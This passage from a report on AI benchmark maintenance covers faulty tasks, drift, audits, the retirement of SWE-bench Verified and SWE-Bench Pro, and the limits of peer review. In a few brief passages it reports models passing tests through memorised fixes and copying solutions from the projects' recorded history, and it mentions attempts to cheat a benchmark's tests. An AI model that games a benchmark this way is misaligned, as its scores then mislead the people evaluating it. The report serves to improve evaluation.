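Most of the faults were mundane, most commonly mismatched library versions and hard-coded file paths that did not exist on the testers' machine. The three complete failures also came from set-up problems, not from scripts that took too long. Whether a benchmark queried a commercial model over the internet or used a model the testers had downloaded made no clear difference.

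A mismatched library version may result from age, but a path that exists only on the author's computer would have stopped other people from running the script on the day of release. Some of this code probably never worked for anyone else, however recently its authors had updated it. The study can't show how much, because the researchers tested each repository at only one point in time.

### One library, two repairs

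Chu and colleagues looked closely at failures caused by version 1.0.0 of OpenAI's Python library, which replaced the command for requesting a reply with one that has a different name and structure.

Of the 27 repositories, 21 used the library, and six of those had a fault related to the change. Four used the old command without specifying a library version, so a new user would normally install the latest version and get an error. Pinning the old version would have prevented this. The other two mixed old and new commands, so no single version of the library could run all their code.

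The two testers found these faults separately and repaired them differently. One rewrote the commands, following OpenAI's migration guide. The other left the commands alone and either added code to translate them or changed the library's internals. Both methods got the benchmarks running. A researcher who made similar repairs might well publish a score without mentioning them.

It is less clear whether such repairs change scores. Chu and colleagues did not publish scores from the two repaired versions. They cite a report on the library's GitHub page that different versions gave significantly different responses to the same prompt with the same random seed. This is weak evidence, because a model's answers can vary between identical requests anyway.

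A repair that only translates a command should leave the question and the settings unchanged, and most repairs of this kind are probably harmless. The risk is greater if the repair also changes how the code handles errors. For example, if a jailbreak benchmark records every failed request as an empty answer and its grader treats empty answers as refusals, a model with a poor connection would look safer than it is.

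### Benchmarks and other research code

Stale repositories are common throughout research, not only among benchmarks. Chu and colleagues compared the 27 benchmark repositories with 168 from other papers on the same three topics, and the benchmark repositories were better maintained on most measures.

Benchmark authors were about twice as likely as other authors to publish a repository (87% of papers against 44%). Their repositories also had more commits, averaging 0.33 a day against 0.16 for the others. A randomly chosen benchmark repository would have more commits than a randomly chosen repository from the other group roughly 69% of the time.

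Benchmark authors also seemed to reply to users' reports faster, but this result depends on which benchmarks are included. When Chu and colleagues repeated the analysis 31 times, leaving out a different benchmark each time, the difference was statistically significant in only 16.

Benchmark authors did more work on their code, but the time since the last commit did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.49). It is apparently normal for research code on these topics to become inactive after a while, whether or not it belongs to a benchmark. Inactivity may matter more for benchmarks, though, because other researchers need to run them again whenever a new model comes out.

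Chu and colleagues also examined whether researchers favour benchmarks with better code. They measured adoption mainly by citations per day, excluding self-citations. Papers with runnable code had significantly more citations than papers without accessible code (p = 0.004). So did papers whose code ran without changes (p = 0.005), while papers whose code needed repairs had no significant advantage.

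Code quality, as measured by automatic code checkers and the frequency of commits, had no significant correlation with citations. Citations were more closely tied to author prominence. Citations per day had a correlation of 0.71 with the highest h-index among a paper's authors, a measure of how many well-cited papers a person has written.

This does not prove that working code attracts users. The comparison group of papers without accessible code had at most seven members. Only three benchmarks had code that never ran, too few to show whether they fared worse than the rest. Popularity could also lead to working code, because a popular benchmark has more users to report bugs and its authors have more reason to fix them. Citations are only a rough measure of use, since researchers often cite a benchmark without running it.

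### Missing materials in medicine

The largest set of figures on medical benchmarks covers what authors released, not whether the code runs. *InclusionMed* found that 104 of its 388 candidates (27%) came with enough material for direct reproduction. Another 111 (29%) had some of the material, 80 (21%) had restricted or conditional access, and 93 (24%) had no public material for reproduction.

Nearly all of the benchmarks are from 2025 or 2026, so age can't explain these gaps. In most cases the authors presumably never released the missing parts. Some may have had good reasons, such as protecting patients' records.

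The 27% is probably closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of how many benchmarks work. The team ran only the eight that had passed its audit, and some of the other 96 would presumably fail in the same ways as the safety benchmarks. Comparing the 27% with the 24 of 31 safety papers that had code would also be misleading, because releasing some code is much easier than releasing everything another group needs to repeat the test.

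For the four public benchmarks in its ranking, *InclusionMed* took the scoring rules from the original code and built them into its own system instead of simply running the original repositories, even though the materials were complete. This works only if benchmark developers have published their scoring rules in a form that others can follow.

### Who does the upkeep

Chu and colleagues blame academic incentives for the state of the code. They argue that peer review and citation counts reward new ideas, regardless of whether anyone can maintain the software. The people who lose time over bad code are often early-career researchers, who have little say in how the system works. Grants run out and researchers move on to other subjects, but the libraries their code depends on keep changing.

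This explanation is plausible and fits the finding that well-kept code brought no more citations. The study did not test it directly, for example by asking benchmark authors why they had stopped. The link between runnable code and citations suggests that authors have at least some reason to release code that works, but they have much less reason to check it again two years later.

Solanke proposes treating upkeep as part of a benchmark's quality, so that authors get credit for it. Meeting this standard would be harder for a doctoral student, who may be the only person who understands the code, than for a company, which can assign an engineer to the benchmark. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that public assessments like theirs could put unfair pressure on individuals and small teams.

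Recent commits would be a particularly bad basis for giving credit, because authors could qualify with trivial edits while those with finished benchmarks would lose out. Several of Chu and colleagues' recommendations would take a small team little work and need doing only once, including pinning the important libraries, removing file paths that are specific to one computer, and providing a short example that shows whether the set-up has worked. Authors could also supply a container, which packages a program with the software it needs, but only one of the repositories in the study offered one. Checking from time to time that everything still runs is the recommendation that takes continuing work.

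A central team can also maintain many benchmarks at once. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of this work on Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 70 benchmarks that run on the same software. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set up the collection with two non-profits, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Volunteers do much of the work, rewriting published benchmarks in five-week programmes with one project manager for every five to ten engineers.

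The volunteers check a rewritten benchmark by running a leading model on it and comparing the score with the original result. If the two scores differ by more than 5%, someone has to find out why. According to Abbas and colleagues, such differences occur fairly often because authors don't publish their exact settings, such as the temperature. Some of the original code also has bugs. Whenever somebody updates a benchmark's code, the team has to repeat its manual tests.

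To limit costs, volunteers often test only a random subset, with a ceiling of $100 or 10–20% of the items. For the timetable benchmark, 20% would be 40 questions. If a model answers 85% of the full set correctly, its score on 40 random questions has a standard error of more than 5 percentage points, so even a perfect copy would quite often miss the 5% target by chance. Abbas and colleagues recognise that small samples add noise and can miss rare but important cases.

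The UK AI Security Institute paid for the development and maintenance of the Inspect Evals collection, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy supported volunteer coordination. By September 2025 the collection had grown to more than 90 benchmarks. In Arcadia Impact's funding appeal, *Inspect Evals*, the maintainers argued that without the collection people would have to use unmaintained research code from individual repositories.

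Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new benchmarks on 8 May 2026. According to its *About the Register*, maintaining quality and compatibility in a single package "was not sustainable" as the number of benchmarks grew. Authors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to it. The register lists one exact commit for each benchmark. According to the user guide, users download that commit, install its dependencies and run it.

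Under this system, the date of a repository's last change is even less informative about the benchmark, because users run the listed commit regardless of later changes. Everyone starts from the same code, but if an outside change breaks that code, someone has to repair the author's repository and then update the register entry.

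## Faults found after release, repairs and retirement

Buchanan and colleagues found that 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, needed repair. They released a corrected version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, and ran 19 agents (each a model together with its harness) on both versions. Scores changed by up to 12 percentage points, but no agent moved more than three places in the ranking.

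### Maintenance debt

Buchanan and colleagues use the term "benchmark maintenance debt" for the backlog of faulty tasks that must be repaired or removed to keep a benchmark valid. As the backlog grows, scores become a worse measure of the ability the benchmark is meant to test.

Unresolved fault reports can build up quickly even in a maintained benchmark. Before release, Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, checks by language models and deliberate attempts to cheat its tests, but within months its issue trackers held more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks.

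The most common fault was a mismatch between the instructions and the grader, which affected 16 of the 28 tasks (57%). In the query-optimize task, the grader failed any agent that changed even a single byte of the database file, but the instructions did not mention this rule until the repair.

Task drift affected 12 tasks (43%), and it can make a task easier as well as harder. In overfull-hbox, a typesetting task, the environment no longer built properly, so the grader had nothing correct to compare answers against and accepted some it should have rejected.

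Eight tasks (29%) had an inadequate environment, meaning that a correct solution existed but could not run reliably with the memory, time, processor power or system settings provided. In caffe-cifar-10, compiling on many processor cores at once could use up all the memory. Task contributors had based the limits on their own resource use, and some limits were too tight.

The three percentages add up to more than 100 because some tasks had several faults. Sixteen tasks had no drift, so their faults were presumably there at release. Such a fault can be harmless for months, until a better model finds a valid solution that the grader's author didn't anticipate.

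### How the audit worked

A user's complaint shows that something went wrong, but not why. Some repairs that users proposed for Terminal-Bench only hid the symptom, for example by making the grader accept a wider range of text. Buchanan and colleagues therefore set up a four-step process.

1. **Evidence.** An AI agent collects the task's files, records of earlier attempts and reports from users. It organises this material without judging it.
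2. **Audit.** Another agent looks for the three kinds of fault, or records that it found none. It has to point to the exact location of a fault and draft a repair.
3. **Reference-solution check.** A third agent challenges the diagnosis, rebuilds the environment and runs the solution that is known to be correct.
4. **Human decision.** The maintainers accept, change or reject the repair. The agents can go through up to five rounds of drafting, but they have no permission to alter the benchmark.

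The third step is there mainly because AI auditors were bad at recognising drift. Three cheaper models agreed fairly well on which tasks had a fault (kappa of 0.55 to 0.77), but poorly on which had drifted (0.21 to 0.41). A reference solution that used to work and now fails is much better evidence of drift. However, this check can miss drift that makes a task easier, because the reference solution may still work.

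*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing agent tasks, warns that a fix can itself make a task impossible, so the reference solution is worth running again after a repair.

The workflow flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that the maintainers eventually repaired, for a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because the workflow had helped to choose the repairs. Buchanan and colleagues treat it as a way to decide what people should look at first.

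A fairer test used 34 tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection of tasks from other benchmarks. The workflow flagged 14 of them. The Harbor team then reviewed all 34 by hand and confirmed 12 of the flags. The workflow had missed a wrong reference answer, a grader whose verdicts varied from run to run, a question with two plausible answers, and two bugs in shared grading code.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, tested a different AI auditor on Terminal-Bench 2.0. They compared its findings with an earlier draft of the maintainers' repairs, which the auditor had not seen. It found 14 of 21 known faults, or 17 counting partial matches. It also flagged 11 tasks that were not in the draft. The researchers checked its 11 findings on seven of those tasks by hand and judged eight of the findings fully correct. The draft covered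 22 tasks and the final list 28, so the maintainers may have added some of the 11 flagged tasks later, but more than 28 tasks could be faulty.

Terminal-Bench does not seem to be unusually faulty. Wang and colleagues ran their auditor on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks. The share was 13.2% in mathematics and 42.2% in safety, where graders often have to judge long answers. These figures are rough. People checked 56 of the major findings and judged 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. The researchers also chose the benchmarks selectively, taking them from recent model releases and one conference and leaving out tests with subjective grading.

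Fault counts are lower when the standard of proof is stricter. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports 12 faults in the 102 tasks of ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming, counting only those that the benchmark's authors confirmed. Some of these faults made a task impossible.

### What the repairs did to scores

Across the 19 agents, the rank correlation between the old and new versions of Terminal-Bench was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. A reader would therefore learn much the same from either version about which agents are strong and which are weak, but two agents next to each other in the ranking could easily swap places.

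Buchanan and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results: new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score. An agent that scored 60% on version 2.0 would be expected to score about 64.5% on version 2.1.

The line describes the average and is unreliable for converting one agent's score. Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness scored more than 7 points above it and rose three places, whereas GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness scored below it. The two weakest agents, both under 40% on the old version, scored lower on the new version, although the line predicts a gain for them. Nineteen of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, and making a hard task solvable adds little to the score of an agent that rarely solves hard tasks.

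A few tasks account for most of the change. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over all agents, for six of the repaired tasks.

| Task | Fault | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | Instruction and grader disagree | 5% | 80% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | Disagreement and inadequate environment | 5% | 69% |
| mteb-retrieve | Disagreement and drift | 15% | 42% |
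| crack-7z-hash | Inadequate environment | 75% | 87% |
| overfull-hbox | Drift | 53% | 37% |
| make-doom-for-mips | Drift | 7% | 2% |

Across all 28 repaired tasks, the average pass rate rose from about 35% to 48%, which adds roughly 4.2 points to a score on the full 89 tasks. Five tasks whose grader had been rejecting valid solutions, including the first two in the table, account for 3.4 of those points.

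Drift lowered scores much less. It was the only fault in eight of the repaired tasks. After repair, the pass rate fell in six of them, stayed the same in one and rose in one. Most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. According to the paper's list of changes, the maintainers altered only the reference solution in five of the eight, which agents never see. A reference solution is a fixed series of commands that fails when a package changes, but an agent can often read the error message and try something else.

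In Terminal-Bench, the faults that changed scores most were mistakes in the original tasks, which would have distorted results just as much on the day of release. They were not caused by drift, the fault one would expect in a neglected repository. This is a single benchmark, within a year or so of its release, so drift may do more damage over a longer period.

### A second test of drift

Software documentation changes constantly, so it is well suited to studying drift. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) examined FreshStack, a benchmark for search systems. Each system must search a large collection of code and documentation for passages that help answer a programmer's question. The study covers 203 questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models.

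Kuissi and colleagues built the collection twice from the same ten GitHub repositories, using their contents as of October 2024 and October 2025. Over that year, LangChain's main repository shrank by about two-thirds, from 11,037 passages to 3,628. One language model had split the answers into 640 key facts, and another judged which passages in each version supported them.

All but one of the 640 facts still had support in 2025, so 202 of the 203 questions remained fully answerable. But the share of useful passages from LangChain's main repository fell from 51% in 2024 to 25% in 2025, while the share from LlamaIndex, a competing toolkit, grew from 16% to 23%.

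The researchers then tested 14 search models on both collections and used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is based on how many of the 91 pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings.

| What the metric measures | Kendall's tau | Pairs that swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant passages in the top 50 results | 0.978 | 1 of 91 |
| Quality and variety of the top 10 results | 0.846 | 7 of 91 |
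| Share of key facts covered by the top 20 results | 0.692 | 14 of 91 |

How much drift matters therefore depends on the metric. On the first metric, two neighbouring models swapped places and no other ranks changed. On the last, the smallest of the three Qwen3 models fell from fifth to ninth.

The result is encouraging, but it applies to an updated benchmark. The questions were still usable a year later without changes, but Kuissi and colleagues had to work out again which passages were relevant in the 2025 collection, because with the 2024 list, a system that found the right passage in its new location would have got no credit. The study also covers only one subject, and language models made all the relevance judgements.

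### Repair, filter, refresh or freeze

Maintainers who know that a benchmark has faults can respond in four main ways, and each has a cost.

| Response | What the maintainers do | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Correct the faulty tasks | Direct comparison with old scores, and a lot of expert time |
| Filter | Delete the faulty tasks | Coverage, often of the hardest material |
| Refresh | Replace old tasks with new ones | A constant set of tasks, and the time spent checking the old ones |
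| Freeze | Save exact copies of packages, websites and data | Realism, as the copies grow out of date |

Repair keeps the most content, but two careful teams can repair the same task differently. Before Terminal-Bench 2.1 came out, the Chinese AI company Z.ai published its own corrected edition, Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified, which changed the environment of all 89 tasks and the instructions of 11. According to Z.ai, the environment changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

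For version 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues repaired the same 11 tasks but adopted Z.ai's solution in only four. Where an instruction did not match the grader, Z.ai told the agent what the grader checked for. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the grader to accept any correct solution, arguing that Z.ai's approach reveals part of the answer. Z.ai had also adapted the tasks to one harness and, in five of them, told the agent that it could not view images. Scores from the two editions are therefore not interchangeable, even though the task names are the same.

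Filtering out faulty tasks takes less work than repairing them, but it can make a benchmark easier than it should be. When Wang and colleagues removed every task their auditor had flagged, average performance on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose by 9.6%. Some of that increase probably comes from deleting tasks that were both faulty and hard. The maintainers repaired 28 tasks in version 2.1, and seven of them still had pass rates below 20%. Filtering would have removed those seven tasks, along with useful information about what agents can't yet do.

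Refreshing a benchmark with new tasks mainly protects against leaked answers. LiveCodeBench, for example, keeps adding programming problems that are too new for models to have trained on. But adding tasks can also introduce mistakes. *Every benchmark is broken*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes frequent problems with incorrect or insufficient test cases in LiveCodeBench.

Freezing stops drift, but it also preserves any mistakes in the frozen copy, and it does not work for every task. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing bugs in real software, without internet access so that models cannot look up the answers. It leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks that do not run reliably in its set-up, some because their tests need a network connection.

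Maintainers combine these methods. The repairs to Terminal-Bench included freezing tasks that depended on an outside package or service. The team removed the dependency if it could and otherwise pinned it.

Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by correcting some and removing others. In May 2026 it put a warning on the benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a second version a month later. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Seven of the removed problems were among the 50 hardest.

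Mathematics problems don't depend on websites or packages, so drift can't explain these errors. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections, while rankings stayed broadly similar. Corrections to Terminal-Bench also changed the scores more than the rankings.

### Version numbers

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) recommends putting the version next to the benchmark's name wherever it appears and giving each version a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code like those journals give to papers. When maintainers correct a benchmark, they should explain which parts remain valid and how to interpret earlier results.

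For scores without a version number, San Joaquin and colleagues suggest going by the date. If a developer reported a result before a new version came out, readers can assume that it refers to the old one. A result reported afterwards could refer to either version, because a developer may go on using the old one for months.

Epoch AI's record of its changes to SWE-bench Verified shows how version numbers can help. On 12 February 2026 it changed the harness, the environments and the limits on how much text a model could process, and scores improved significantly. Epoch AI named the new set-up version 2.0.0, retested key models and removed older results from its default graph. It then released versions 2.0.1 to 2.0.3, which it did not expect to affect existing scores.

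These version numbers refer to Epoch AI's way of running the test. The benchmark's developers number their own software separately, and Epoch AI built its environments from the developers' version 2.1.0. Readers could therefore take "SWE-bench Verified 2.0" to mean different things.

SWE-bench Verified scores can be based on different numbers of tasks. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while later Anthropic releases used all 500. Epoch AI itself uses 484 and expects leaving out the other 16 to make little difference. Without them, GPT-5 Mini's score on the benchmark developers' leaderboard would be 59.8% instead of 59.9%. In the worst case, leaving them out would add 3.2 points to the score of a model that solved every task except those 16.

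### What was wrong with SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to correct an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench (2023), by filtering its tasks. SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a user's report of a problem and the code as it was before the developers fixed it. The model changes the code without seeing the tests that the developers wrote for their own fix, and the grader then runs those tests.

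Some of SWE-bench's tests rejected correct solutions, and some of its issue reports were too vague. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented these as a more reliable measure of how well models solve real software problems. Scores on them became a standard part of announcements of new models.

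Eighteen months later, OpenAI withdrew its support. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

That percentage applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which a strong model had trouble with. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. The true share could be higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the error rate at 5–10%.

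In 49 of the 82 faulty tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One task, from a tool called Pylint, is to change how diagrams show data types. The tests require a function named "get_annotation", which is not in the task description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In 26 tasks, the tests covered extra work that the model had no way to infer. One of these came from a code change that fixed three problems, but the task description covers only one. The remaining seven had other faults.

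Graders can also be too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review solutions that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of these solutions. The three projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks, so the result may not hold for the rest.

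OpenAI also withdrew support because of contamination, meaning that models had seen tasks or answers during training. Epoch AI had rated this risk as high in an earlier review. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, including one each from Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. If a test requires a function name that the task doesn't mention, a model that has memorized the original fix has a large advantage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an "edit_only" setting that the task description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes.

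If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks without such knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so further legitimate gains would have been small and hard to distinguish from gains due to memorization.

### Retiring a benchmark

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. This comes close to retirement because OpenAI created the 500-task selection, but other people run the official leaderboard and anyone can still use the test. In September 2026 Epoch AI was still publishing results on it, with the label "Flawed" beside the benchmark's name.

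San Joaquin and colleagues list seven reasons for withdrawing a benchmark in whole or in part:

- models score close to the maximum;
- test items have leaked into training data;
- the mix of items is so unbalanced that a model can do well by guessing the common answer;
- too many reference answers are wrong;
- the task no longer matters;
- the benchmark rests on assumptions that no longer hold;
- words or labels have changed their meaning.

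They deliberately set no thresholds, and a problem in one part of a benchmark does not necessarily make the rest unusable. They cite a study that estimated errors in 6.49% of all questions in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed. Withdrawing the virology section would remove the worst-affected part.

The proposed procedure starts with an assessment, ideally a regular one. The maintainers then publish a report with their reasons, a timetable, an alternative if there is one, and advice on past scores. Finally, they post a notice wherever they originally published the benchmark, much as journals do when they retract a paper, and contact the users who depend on it most.

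OpenAI's statement gave detailed reasons and suggested an alternative, SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from the company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. This suggestion turned out to be a mistake. The day after the announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, another LessWrong post, described an AI-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Many of the tests barely checked the feature they were meant to cover. Only a wrong solution could pass one of them, because it was written before the project's developers noticed their own bug.

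The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, also moved its public dashboard from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history.

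Later in 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all 731 tasks), while software engineers in a separate review, five to a task, counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. By then, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

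This 30% is not directly comparable with the 16.4% for SWE-bench Verified, so it doesn't show that the replacement was twice as bad. The SWE-Bench Pro audit screened every task and also counted tests that were too lenient, whereas the SWE-bench Verified audit looked only at tasks that a model had failed to solve reliably. But a similar audit before February would have shown that SWE-Bench Pro had serious problems of its own.

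Somebody must also be willing to announce a benchmark's retirement. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that AI companies have little reason to give up a benchmark on which their models do well, and that a benchmark's creators may want to protect their reputations. An abandoned benchmark may have nobody left to post a notice.

For such cases, they propose that governments, industry groups or public-interest organisations publish lists of benchmarks that people should no longer use. In the European Union, the AI Office could keep a list for tests of dangerous capabilities, and companies would have to update their published results after a benchmark was added to it. Developers could appeal, for example by offering to repair the faulty part. Such a list would be reliable only if the people who compile it run the tests and check the answers.

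## What peer review checks and misses

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences. A conference sends each submitted paper to several other researchers, who review it, ask the authors questions and recommend accepting or rejecting it. Reviewers of a benchmark paper mainly judge the paper itself and may look at only a few of the benchmark's questions and answers.

### Four different checks

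Peer review is easy to confuse with three other checks on a benchmark. Suppose one reference answer in the timetable benchmark is 145 when it should be 155.

| Check | Who does it | What they examine | Would they find the wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review of the paper | A few researchers, before publication | Methods, claims and clarity | Only if the question appears in the paper |
| Inspection of data and code | Reviewers, auditors or maintainers | The files | Yes, if they work out that answer themselves |
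| Independent replication | Another research team | Whether a new run gives the published scores | Probably not |
| Scrutiny by users | Anyone who runs the benchmark | Results that look odd | Probably, once every good model fails the question |

Replication would probably not reveal the mistake, because a second team using the same answer file would also mark 155 as wrong. Its scores would match the original scores, which would make the benchmark look more trustworthy than it is.

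### What conferences require

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021. The track received 1,995 papers in 2025, about twice as many as in 2023, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025).

NeurIPS made its rules stricter in 2025. Its call for papers required authors to put new datasets on a public hosting site and provide documented code that runs. Reviewers had to be able to get the data without asking the authors, or the organisers could reject the paper without a full review. Authors also had to submit data and code "in full and final form" by the paper deadline, according to NeurIPS's *DatasetsBenchmarks FAQ*.

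In 2026 the NeurIPS track became "Evaluations & Datasets" and widened its scope to include audits and replications of existing benchmarks. That year's call made double-blind review the default, so reviewers and authors do not know each other's names. In 2025 authors could choose to reveal their names to reviewers. Anonymity could matter for benchmarks, because Chu and colleagues found citations closely tied to author prominence.

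The 2026 rules on code are less clear. The call for papers requires code if the main contribution is something other people will run, such as a benchmark suite. But the NeurIPS guidelines for reviewers have a separate category for new benchmarks, in which code is only "strongly encouraged". If a submission has no code, reviewers have to decide whether the explanation for its absence is convincing. Two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether a benchmark without code is acceptable.

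Under the same guidelines, reviewers check that they can open the data and consider whether another team could rerun the benchmark from the paper. If the main contribution is a software tool, they also check that the code is accessible, documented and executable. They do not have to check any particular number of questions or reproduce the reported scores. For datasets larger than 4 gigabytes, authors must supply a small sample, and a busy reviewer might well look only at that.

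Other conferences require less of reviewers. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, told its 2026 reviewers that they did not have to read supplementary material, where code and data often appear. ICSME, a software maintenance conference, does not require its 2026 reviewers to run code. They only comment on whether the authors have included what they promised in the paper.

Reviewers also have little time. The main review period for the 2026 NeurIPS track lasted four weeks. For that year's ICLR, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each, according to ICLR (2026). At five minutes each, checking the 200 questions in the timetable benchmark would take one reviewer nearly 17 hours.

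### What reviewers notice

The best direct evidence about reviewers of benchmark papers comes from an anonymous survey that NeurIPS ran after the 2025 track. Of the 155 reviewers who responded, 77% found the datasets easy to access and about 10% had difficulties, mostly because of broken or missing links and very large files. Another 11% reviewed the papers without looking at the datasets directly.

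The true share who never opened the data may be higher. Only about 6% of the track's 2,680 reviewers responded, and those who did were probably more conscientious than average. The survey also does not show how closely the reviewers who did open the data looked at it, since reading ten rows would count as inspection.

Of the 851 authors who responded, 58% agreed that the new requirements led to fairer or more thorough reviews, while 25% thought review quality needed to improve. Some complained that reviewers took little part in the discussion after authors had replied, or relied on feedback written by AI. The organisers concluded that the pool of reviewers did not cover enough specialist subjects. This is a serious limitation for a medical benchmark, because a reviewer without medical training usually can't tell whether a reference answer is right.

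The track's chairs found reviewers' scores hard to use. They suggest that scores tend to be higher and closer together than for other papers, partly because a dataset is less often "technically incorrect" than a new method. Two papers with the same average could have very different merits. The chairs therefore asked senior colleagues to rank the papers they handled and to explain in writing the merits of any paper that scored below the track's average.

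A dataset can look technically correct in a paper and still contain many faulty items. Wang and colleagues' AI auditor flagged major faults in about a quarter of the tasks it examined, and a reviewer would have to open individual tasks to see most of these faults.

Research on peer review in general suggests that each reviewer comments on only part of a paper. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) analysed reviews of 3,900 NeurIPS and ICLR papers and sorted the comments into 23 topics, such as quality, clarity and originality. A single reviewer covered about five of them on average. Four reviewers who each chose five topics at random would together cover about 15, but real reviewers would probably cover fewer because they tend to notice the same obvious problems.

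Peer review seems to improve papers. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) compared first drafts with the final versions of accepted papers. Papers with mid-to-low initial scores changed most in length. Language models also scored both versions with the authors' names removed, and the larger model from each of two families rated the final versions significantly higher. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that authors' replies to reviewers were most useful for borderline papers, where a thoughtful answer could change a reviewer's mind.

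These studies cover papers of all kinds, and there seems to be no comparable study of benchmark papers alone. Review can also make a paper longer or clearer without improving the benchmark's questions. To find out whether review improves benchmarks, researchers would need to compare the data files from before and after review and count the corrected items.

Many mistakes remain after review. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran an AI checker on 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the machine-learning journal TMLR. It looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and inconsistent numbers, and found an average of 4.7 per paper.

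Most of the mistakes were minor, but 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers had at least one that might change a result or mislead a reader. One paper described a dataset as having 30 million pairs of items when it had about 0.3 million.

People examined 316 of the checker's findings and confirmed 83%. When the researchers planted 90 mistakes in their own papers, the checker found 60% of them, so the true totals could well be higher. The results cover only mistakes that remained after peer review, not those reviewers had already caught. The checker also read only the papers, so it could not find wrong answers in a benchmark's data.

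AI tools could help reviewers check more of a benchmark, but the 2026 NeurIPS track does not allow reviewers to use language models at all, partly to keep submissions confidential. Authors may run such checks before they submit.

### How many benchmarks are unreviewed

Solanke's catalogue has the most widely applicable count of unreviewed safety benchmarks. Solanke found 46 benchmarks available only as arXiv preprints and writes that these make up 36% of benchmarks, but this percentage is easy to misread.

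The catalogue contains 195 benchmarks, of which 46 is 24%. The 36% appears to be a share of the benchmarks whose place of publication Solanke knew, since the accompanying chart covers only those. There would be about 128 of them, because 46 is 36% of 128.

That leaves about 67 benchmarks with no known place of publication. The share of unreviewed benchmarks could therefore be anywhere from 24%, if reviewers assessed all of these, to 58% (113 of 195), if they assessed none.

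The count also goes out of date, because a conference may accept a paper long after its authors post it. It covers only safety benchmarks. Company announcements and leaderboards without a paper are common elsewhere, so the share could be quite different for other tests, such as those of programming.

Solanke's main example of an influential preprint is AdvBench, a set of harmful requests for testing whether an attack can get past a model's safety training. It had received more than 2,600 citations without appearing in a peer-reviewed venue. Solanke takes this as a sign of how quickly researchers can build on work that nobody has formally reviewed.

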